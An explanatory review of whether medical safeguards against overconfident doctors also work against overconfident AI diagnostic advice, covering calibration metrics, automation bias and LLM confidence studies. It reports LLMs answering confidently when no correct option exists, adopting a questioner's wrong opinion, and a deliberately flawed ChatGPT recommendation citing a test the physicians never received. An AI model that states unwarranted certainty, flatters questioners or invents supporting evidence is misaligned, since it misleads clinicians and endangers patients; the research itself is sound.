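# Do safeguards against overconfident medical experts also work against overconfident AI?

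## Overconfidence, calibration and deference in diagnosis

Overconfidence means being surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. A doctor who is 90% sure of each of ten diagnoses and gets seven right is overconfident, even if seven is a good score for such cases. Hospitals and medical schools have tried to catch overconfident doctors' errors with second opinions from colleagues, checklists of diagnoses they might forget, and calibration feedback. This feedback tells doctors how their past diagnoses turned out, so that their future confidence better matches their accuracy.

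Doctors now also take diagnostic advice from AI systems, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language, as ChatGPT does. An LLM can give a wrong diagnosis in the same assured tone as a right one, and a clinician may believe it. It is unclear whether medicine's existing safeguards against overconfidence also work against these errors, because they were designed for doctors who are too sure of their own decisions, rather than for doctors deciding whether to trust a system that sounds sure.

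Diagnostic error is common. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites US estimates that diagnostic errors occur at a rate of about 5% in outpatient care, affecting some 12 million adults a year, and that they kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year. Neither estimate shows how many errors are due to overconfidence. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) mentions a review of closed malpractice claims over missed or delayed emergency diagnoses, in which 96% of cases involved cognitive factors such as mistaken judgment. But patients who sue are not a random sample, and a mistaken judgment is not necessarily an overconfident one.

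### How certainty leads to error

Berner and Graber (2008) argued in *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* that overconfidence causes some diagnostic errors. Doctors reach most diagnoses by fast, automatic thinking, and most of those diagnoses are right. But in Berner and Graber's view, doctors generally underestimate the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, partly for reasons internal to them and partly because the system they work in reinforces the tendency.

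Too much certainty often leads to premature closure, where the doctor settles on a diagnosis before considering what else it could be. Hartigan and colleagues describe a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is red, warm and painful, which fits cellulitis, a skin infection. Recent surgery, immobility and a contraceptive pill would point towards a blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor will learn those facts only by asking, and a doctor who is sure of cellulitis has little reason to ask.

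This explanation requires that confidence stay high when accuracy falls, and that high confidence cut the diagnostic search short. An online experiment with 118 American internists provides evidence on both points. Each doctor worked through four vignettes (written patient cases), two easier and two harder. The cases unfolded in stages, from the history through the physical examination to the tests, and at each stage the doctors wrote down up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, at 6.4 compared with 7.2. If the ratings are read as percentages, which is a loose reading, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and about 58 on the harder. Higher confidence was also associated with fewer requests for further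 tests. The doctors consulted reference works more often on the harder cases, so they had noticed the difficulty, but their confidence ratings barely reflected it. The 58-point gap should be interpreted cautiously, since almost any confidence will look excessive on cases that nearly everybody fails.

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, looked more closely at how doctors search for information. In three online experiments, family physicians in England read a short description of a patient, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In the second experiment, 248 of them could then request up to seven further items, such as family history or an examination result, which the researchers had written to favour no diagnosis. For each additional point of certainty, doctors requested about 8% fewer items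 and had about a third lower odds of changing their diagnosis. More certain doctors also rated the neutral items as better support for the diagnosis they already favoured, by about half a point out of ten per point of certainty.

That last result is the most worrying, because seeing support in information that offers none is harder to justify than the other behaviours. A doctor who is probably right may reasonably stop early, or keep her diagnosis when nothing has counted against it. The items were not perfectly neutral, though. "No blood in stool" surely counts slightly against bowel cancer, and doctors saw far more support in the same items for irritable bowel syndrome than for cancer. Still, the link between certainty and perceived support held after the researchers allowed for how serious the first diagnosis was.

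Kourtidis and colleagues measured certainty but did not manipulate it, so something else, such as familiarity with the complaint, could have produced both the certainty and the short search. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) came closer to a causal test, though with 86 American undergraduates rather than doctors. Some studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes before diagnosing invented patients, some kept the sheet throughout, and some never saw it. When the students could choose whether to see more symptoms, the groups were about equally accurate. Yet the five-minute group's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 30 points, compared with roughly 12 to 22 points in the other two groups. At the first opportunity, it asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% for the others. The experiment varied knowledge rather than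 confidence, so greater confidence is a likely but unproven reason that the five-minute group asked for less information.

Doctors are not overconfident about everything. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a 2026 survey of anaesthesiology residents, respondents got 80.9% of the items right but felt confident of only 64.2%. Yet half of them gave at least one confident wrong answer. A group that is underconfident on average can still make many dangerous, confident errors, which is one reason to be careful when measuring overconfidence.

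### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated doctor is 80% confident in each of a set of diagnoses, eight in ten turn out correct. The usual measures of a mismatch can disagree, as five invented cases can show. In these cases, a right answer counts as 100 and a wrong one as 0.

| Case | Stated confidence | Answer | Gap in points |
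|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | right | 5 |
| B | 90% | right | 10 |
| C | 85% | wrong | 85 |
| D | 45% | right | 55 |
| E | 35% | wrong | 35 |

The simplest measure is *bias*, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the bias is +10 points. Positive values mean overconfidence and negative values mean underconfidence. Hong and colleagues call this measure the bias index, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) calls it the over–under index, and work on language models often uses "confidence–accuracy gap". The measure has two weaknesses. Overconfidence on some cases cancels underconfidence on others. Bias also changes with accuracy as well as with confidence, as Hong and colleagues caution, citing earlier work. If a doctor learns more medicine but her confidence stays the same, she will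 look less overconfident even though she is no better at judging her own accuracy.

*Absolute error* is the average size of the gaps in the last column of the table, which is 38 points. Gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel, but the measure can give a doctor a worse score for stating her confidence accurately. If she is right 60% of the time and says 60% every time, her absolute error is 48 points. If she said 100% every time, it would fall to 40.

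*Expected calibration error* avoids this by comparing like with like. One sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

With two bins, cases A, B and C fall in the one above 50% confidence. Their mean confidence is 90% and their accuracy is 66.7%, a gap of 23.3 points. Cases D and E fall in the bin below 50%, with a mean confidence of 40% and an accuracy of 50%, a gap of 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives 3/5 × 23.3 + 2/5 × 10 = 18 points. This figure depends a lot on the choice of bins. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, which is sensible when there are many cases. Here, ten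 bins would leave most of the five cases alone in a bin and raise the figure back to 38 points. It is easy to test a language model on hundreds of cases, but a single doctor seldom has that many with known outcomes.

A doctor can also be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in deciding which diagnoses to check. If she says she is 60% confident every time and is right 60% of the time, she has zero bias and zero calibration error, but she is as confident when she is wrong as when she is right. Psychologists use the word *resolution* for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, measured both calibration and resolution using 50 photographs of skin conditions. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 points among dermatologists, 5.5 among residents and 14.8 among medical students.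 The correlation between confidence and accuracy (where 0 means no relation) was 0.35, 0.23 and 0.07 respectively, and the students' figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The students were therefore overconfident, and their confidence gave almost no indication of which diagnoses were right. Across all the groups, 12.1% of the responses to melanomas combined a wrong diagnosis with advice to do nothing. The photographs came without a patient history, so participants had less information than they would in a clinic.

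### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists described it in aviation and healthcare well before today's AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output. *Black Box Warning* (2023) mentions a study of commission errors with electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led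 to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because no one files an incident report when a doctor ignores good advice, but it may still do harm. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic vignettes by itself, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. Access to the model therefore helped physicians very little, but the scores alone don't show whether they rejected correct answers from the model or never got them.

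The 74% in that trial is the *unaided baseline*, meaning how well the same or comparable clinicians do on the same cases without AI. An experimenter who omits it cannot tell mistakes the AI caused from mistakes the doctor would have made anyway.

Reducing over-reliance on AI can increase under-reliance. A clinician who ignores the AI altogether avoids over-reliance but also rejects its correct advice. She needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong, rather than more or less trust in all of it. This seems to be hard. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), ten physicians at a Japanese university judged whether an AI's list contained the right diagnosis and were correct in 61.5% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from tossing a coin.

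Doctors may also be less likely to reconsider a diagnosis when a computer agrees with it. Kourtidis and colleagues had hoped that a computerised list of possible diagnoses would make doctors less certain. When the list included the most likely diagnosis, which was also the doctor's own, only 9.4% changed their minds. When the researchers removed that diagnosis from the list, 18.9% did, about the same as the 18.0% who changed with no list at all. The doctors who saw the shortened list were a separate, later sample, so the groups are not perfectly comparable. But the results suggest that some doctors looked for their own diagnosis on the list and felt reassured when they found it.

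### What the safeguards do, and to whom

A second opinion brings in somebody who has not yet committed to the diagnosis. Its value depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which two readers, human or machine, fail on the same cases. If two readers each miss 10 cancers in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer about once in 100. If they find the same cancers difficult, they can both miss the same 10, and the second reader then catches nothing the first missed. Hartigan and colleagues found that additional independent readings of mammograms modestly raised cancer detection, while second opinions on pathology specimens and other images had variable effects. They also warn against relying too much on an authoritative consultant, which is close to the worry about relying too much on AI.

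Checklists reduce how much a tired or stressed doctor has to remember, and a diagnostic checklist can remind a doctor of alternatives they had stopped looking for. Some checklists also serve as *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes a person think a case through before accepting an answer. The form of cognitive forcing that matters most for AI is *commit-first*, where the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

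Calibration feedback is meant to help more indirectly, by making doctors' doubts a better guide to which of their cases are at high risk of error. Clinicians have to recognise those cases because no hospital can apply every check to every patient, as *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) points out. The feedback should also spare some patients needless tests, since *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) lists overtesting among the results of misjudging one's own accuracy.

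The colleague, the checklist and the feedback are all meant to make an overconfident doctor search further before she settles on her own decision. With AI advice, the confident party is the AI, and the safeguard has to protect the doctor who decides whether to follow it. She may not be overconfident, and a modest doctor who readily assumes that others know better could well be most at risk.

These safeguards work differently when an AI makes the diagnosis. A clinician who reviews the AI's diagnosis is already giving a second opinion, but a poor one if she reads the AI's answer before forming her own. A checklist given to the clinician doesn't change the AI's answer, and she may fill it in with the AI's reasons. Feedback on how often the AI has been right could go to the clinician, or developers could use it to adjust the confidence that the AI reports.

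Another difference is that a doctor who doubts her own first diagnosis usually gathers more information, whereas a doctor who doubts the AI may simply rely on her own judgment, which is worse than the AI's on some tasks.

### Counting errors avoided and errors added

A fair test of a safeguard therefore has to count both the wrong answers it stops clinicians from accepting and the right answers it leads them to reject. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases. Without a safeguard, clinicians accept 60% of its wrong answers and reject 5% of its right ones. With the safeguard, they accept 45% of the wrong answers and reject 8% of the right ones. Judged only by its effect on over-reliance, the safeguard looks successful, because it cuts acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

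In 100 cases, the AI gives 15 wrong answers and 85 right ones. With the safeguard, clinicians accept wrong answers 15 percentage points less often, which avoids 2.25 errors, but they also reject right answers 3 percentage points more often, which adds 2.55. The safeguard therefore does slight net harm. If the AI were right in 97 of the 100 cases and clinicians behaved the same way, the safeguard would avoid 0.45 errors and add 2.91.

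| Per 100 cases | AI right in 85 | AI right in 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided | 15 × 0.15 = 2.25 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Errors added | 85 × 0.03 = 2.55 | 97 × 0.03 = 2.91 |
| Net change in errors | +0.30 | +2.46 |

If an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a safeguard lowers acceptance of its wrong answers by *w* and raises rejection of its right ones by *r*, the safeguard reduces errors only when (1 − *a*) × *w* is greater than *a* × *r*. With *w* at 15 percentage points and *r* at 3, the safeguard reduces errors if the AI is right in fewer than 83.3% of cases. Above that it adds errors, and adds more as the AI improves. A safeguard that helped clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to keep *r* at zero would reduce errors at any accuracy below 100%, but one that only makes them warier of every answer will eventually add errors as the AI improves.

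For simplicity, the sums assume that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one, and that a clinician who rejects a right answer arrives at a wrong one. The first assumption overstates the safeguard's benefit, because a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another. If that happened half the time, the 2.25 errors avoided would fall to about 1.13. The second assumption may overstate the safeguard's harm, because a doctor who rejects a right answer might order a test and return to that answer after a delay. The sums also count all errors as equally bad, although an overlooked melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If accepting a wrong answer did twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the safeguard would be worth having with the AI that is right 85 times in 100, but still not with the one that is right 97 times in 100.

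Clinicians' behaviour would probably also change as the AI improved. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians might well accept more than 60% of the better system's rare mistakes. A safeguard would then have more errors to correct, but only in the three cases in a hundred where the AI is wrong. If clinicians accepted 60% of those wrong answers, a safeguard that stopped them from accepting any would avoid 1.8 errors per hundred cases, while rejecting an extra 3 percentage points of the right answers would still add 2.91.

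## How an AI's confidence differs from an expert's

A clinician trying to tell an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones might start with its confidence. That confidence can mean several things, which often conflict: the probabilities the LLM assigns to its words, a percentage it states, how consistently it answers when asked again, or how assured its prose sounds.

### Where the confidence comes from

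An LLM writes by computing a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) and then choosing among the likelier ones. On a multiple-choice question, the token that matters is the letter of the answer. The model gives each letter *k* a raw score ℓ, and its probability among the options is

p(k) = exp(ℓ(k)) ÷ Σ exp(ℓ(j))

where the sum runs over all the options. If A scores 3, B and C score 1 and D scores 0, then A gets about 76%, B and C about 10% each, and D about 4%.

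This *token probability* measures how likely the model is to write "A", which is not quite the same as how likely A is to be right. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models on medical exam questions and found expected calibration errors of 24 to 49 points. Adjusting a single parameter removed most of the error. The probabilities were still informative. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, got 43.9% of the English questions wrong overall, but only 9.8% of the fifth on which it was most confident.

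Token probabilities are harder to use when the model writes a diagnosis in its own words, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them. Researchers can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers in ten name the same disease, the agreement is 70%. This takes more computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure the confidence of several models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found them overconfident on problems where their accuracy was low. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

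The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. The model generates this number as it does any other text, one likely token after another, rather than measuring it as an instrument would. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 American licensing-exam questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Typical ratings ran from 90 for one Llama model to 100 for GPT-3.5, whether the answers were right or wrong.

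Bentegeac and colleagues then compared how well stated confidence and token probability separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-4o, stated confidence scored 0.70 and token probability 0.87. For the smallest model, Phi-3-Mini, the figures were 0.51 and 0.71. Token probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

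A language model's stated confidence can be very different from the probability it assigns to its answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3 questions from which they had removed the right option. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while the token probability of its chosen letter averaged 28%, barely more than the 25% expected if all four letters were equally likely.

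Token probabilities are the more informative number, but they are often unavailable. A doctor using an ordinary chat window doesn't see them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because token probabilities were not available for either at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5. Unless the doctor asks for a percentage, she can judge the AI's confidence only from its prose, and fluent prose need not reflect any of these measures.

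### Calibration on medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of recent models. The researchers asked six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties, and then had each model rate its confidence in each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error, in points |
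|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its calibration error was about 50% larger. Averaged across the models, the error also ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, although some of that spread is probably noise because each specialty had only 100 questions. Expected calibration error counts underconfidence the same as overconfidence, so an error of 10 points does not imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues infer.

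Tahermazandarani and colleagues reported whether models were overconfident or underconfident on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 90.9%, but it got 78.4% of the questions right. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 80.9% and 82.8% of its answers right. It was wrong with high confidence on 3.4% of the questions, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had an average stated confidence of 98.7% and got 49.8% right.

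They also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and found that the models' confidence hardly changed. They count this as a failure, which seems harsh. The warnings were false, since the questions were unchanged, and the models answered them about as accurately as before, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to become less confident.

GPT-5 is clearly better calibrated than GPT-4o on exam questions, but newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 general questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the single human tester's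 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within each generation the larger model did better, but size may matter less for images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models answered questions about medical images more accurately but were not consistently better calibrated.

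The improvement also looks much smaller when models have no multiple-choice options. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 dental radiology cases, written in Turkish, that asked for a diagnosis in free text. Average confidence was 89.6% and accuracy 58.8%, a gap of about 31 points. Confidence was only 3.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Similarly, the American internists in the previous section stayed almost as confident on cases that nearly all of them got wrong. The researchers had left the models' extended reasoning modes off, which may have mattered, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues found GPT-5 better calibrated at its standard reasoning setting than at its lowest.

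Exam questions also guarantee that one of the options is right, but doctors have no such assurance with patients. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was more inclined to answer, but its average confidence fell to 69.1%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86.3%. The replacement option was a little unfair, because a question can contain enough information and still not list the right answer.

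Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, avoided that difficulty by telling models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On 250 American exam questions with the right option removed, Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked an answer 55% of the time, GPT-5.4 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 81%. The latest models have become better at estimating how likely their answer to a well-formed question is to be right, but they still often answer questions that have no good answer.

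### Early and late in a case

Doctors usually start with a complaint and a few facts rather than a well-formed question, and draw up a *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes that unfolded in stages, from the differential diagnosis through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the research. At the differential stage, failure rates often exceeded 80%.

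That second figure makes the models look worse than they were. Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model chose every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that listed six of seven expected conditions failed. On their accuracy measure, which evidently allowed partial credit, models scored about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That is still a real weakness, but the models ran without their optional reasoning settings, and no doctors took the same test.

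Doctors also find the early stage of a case hard, so an AI that is weaker early than late can still be stronger than the doctor it advises. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* (April 2026) in which physicians judged diagnoses for 76 emergency patients without knowing who or what had made them. At triage, when the least was known, the AI model's diagnoses were right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians.

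It matters to a doctor relying on the model whether the model sounds less sure at the stage where it is more often wrong. Rao and colleagues did not measure tone or stated confidence, so their results don't show whether it does. They argue that models settle too early on single answers where clinicians keep several possibilities open, but their scoring does not establish this, because a model could fail by listing either too many conditions or too few.

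Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, invented cases of Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The model's confidence averaged 85% when the evidence was strong and complete, 75% to 78% when it was strong but some information was missing, and 64% when information was missing and the evidence was evenly balanced. Overall, the model was underconfident, with 78.4% confidence and 93.5% accuracy. But it was overconfident in cases with conflicting signs and moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline, with 73% confidence and 44% accuracy. That group contained only three cases, each presented three ways.

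Handler and colleagues tested whether models answered prematurely, using written health questions that physicians had judged to need more context. Models did so in 5% to 36% of cases when the question contained signs of urgency, and in 73% to 96% when it seemed harmless. Other LLMs graded the answers, so the exact rates may be off, but the difference is large. It matters because many serious illnesses begin with a vague complaint and no alarming features.

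### A colleague's cues and their AI counterparts

A doctor who asks a colleague for advice has more to go on than the answer itself. The colleague may hesitate, usually has a track record the doctor knows something about, will answer questions, and has something to lose by being wrong. These cues can help the doctor judge the answer, but they aren't foolproof. Even among the dermatologists described earlier, confidence was only loosely related to accuracy.

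AI models are often nearly as confident about hard cases as about easy ones. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with dermatologists on 318 cases. The models' average confidence in their leading diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale and hardly varied between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. A hospital that sent only the low-confidence cases to a specialist would therefore miss many of the difficult ones.

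Developers could make an AI's wording less confident when the model gives its answer a lower probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the ordinary explanations. The models then wrote versions that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the models' token probabilities, people's estimates were more realistic and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Most participants were not experts in the subjects and had little besides the wording to judge by, so specialists might rely on it less.

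Doctors can have a better record of an AI's accuracy than of a colleague's. Boie and colleagues had six models diagnose 2,000 cases with known answers, which nobody asks a consultant to do. But the record is hard to apply. A good score on skin questions is weak evidence of skill in preventive medicine, and a score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of skill in free-text diagnosis. The developer may also replace the model before a doctor has learned how it tends to behave, whereas a colleague's abilities seldom change overnight.

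Questioning an LLM can make people too confident in its answers. It will explain itself for as long as anyone asks, but Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Citations can have a similar effect on doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians. Those who had been wrong on their own adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, and 34% when it did not. Those who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it did not. The study appears to have compared answers that happened to have good citations with those that did not, rather than assigning citations at random, so the citations may not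 explain the whole difference. Even so, the physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to believe an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Visible reasoning may work in the same way. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that in about 84% of evaluations, physicians preferred the reasoning of AI that uses tools such as search, and that their approval of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.61 with their willingness to rely on the resulting plan. They lost trust when the AI went round in circles. Good reasoning should earn trust, but a clear account of a wrong diagnosis can earn it too. LLMs also often adopt a wrong opinion that the questioner lets slip, a risk that is smaller when questioning a confident colleague.

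Having something to lose is the hardest cue to reproduce in an LLM. A colleague who gives bad advice may have to face the patient, the department or a court. An LLM won't, although its developer might. The nearest equivalent is training, which rewards some answers over others but can reward the wrong things. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models rarely abstain because most of their training tasks had an answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite evidence that training on people's ratings of answers distorts a model's internal probabilities. A doctor can take a careful colleague's confidence as a sign that he has considered the consequences of being wrong, but she can't infer that from an LLM's confident tone.

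### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

An assured answer may also affect whether people feel they know enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments, published in July 2026 as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The 3,132 participants came from an online panel and were not clinicians. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. The researchers chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

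| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, AI on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, AI on request | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, AI on request | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have left blank. The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Putting money at stake helped a little. People asked for the AI's advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still declined to answer far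 less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so they respond despite doubt that would otherwise have stopped them. The payments in the second experiment allow a simpler reading, that the AI made people far too confident without changing their threshold. With 10 cents to win or lose, people should expect to gain by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. Participants with AI and money at stake were 73.5% sure on average, so given their confidence, they were usually right to answer. Those without AI were 37.7% sure on average but declined only 21% of the time, which suggests that they were already guessing too freely. If the simpler reading is correct, urging people to admit ignorance would do little good unless it also made them doubt the AI's advice.

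The study shows how people respond to an AI that is almost always wrong, but participants couldn't have known this. Someone used to getting good answers from AI could reasonably have trusted it about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether AI advice reduces how often people decline to answer by as much when it is usually right, which is the more likely situation in a clinic. Instead of just saying "I don't know", a clinician can also order a test, call a specialist or ask the patient to come back. She has usually examined the patient, so she has more evidence to weigh against a wrong answer than most people have about a detail in a film.

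## How often clinicians follow a wrong AI answer

The film experiments show how far people will follow an AI that is almost always wrong. But clinicians know their subject, and a case usually contains some evidence against a wrong diagnosis. Several research groups have measured how often clinicians still follow wrong AI advice, with figures ranging from 7% to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

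### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In 2026 *NEJM AI* published a trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an LLM's advice to physicians in Pakistan. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each then had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference works. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

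Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the same publisher. Without knowing which group the answers came from, three physicians graded them on the quality of the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

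Those averages cover all six cases, and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was twice the overall gap, or about 23 points on the reasoning score and 29 on the leading diagnosis. Physicians offered a flawed recommendation would then still have named the right disease about 62% of the time.

Bihorac (2026), a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes one of the planted errors in the essay *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable autoimmune disease in which muscles tire with use. The AI recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal degeneration of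 the nerves that control movement. To support this, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had never received.

The vignette contained everything a physician needed to reject this answer. The antibodies and the daily pattern of weakness both point to myasthenia, and anyone who looked for the electromyogram would have found none. Looking for it is easy in a case about a page long. In a hospital, where a patient's record can run to hundreds of entries, a doctor might well assume that she had overlooked the test.

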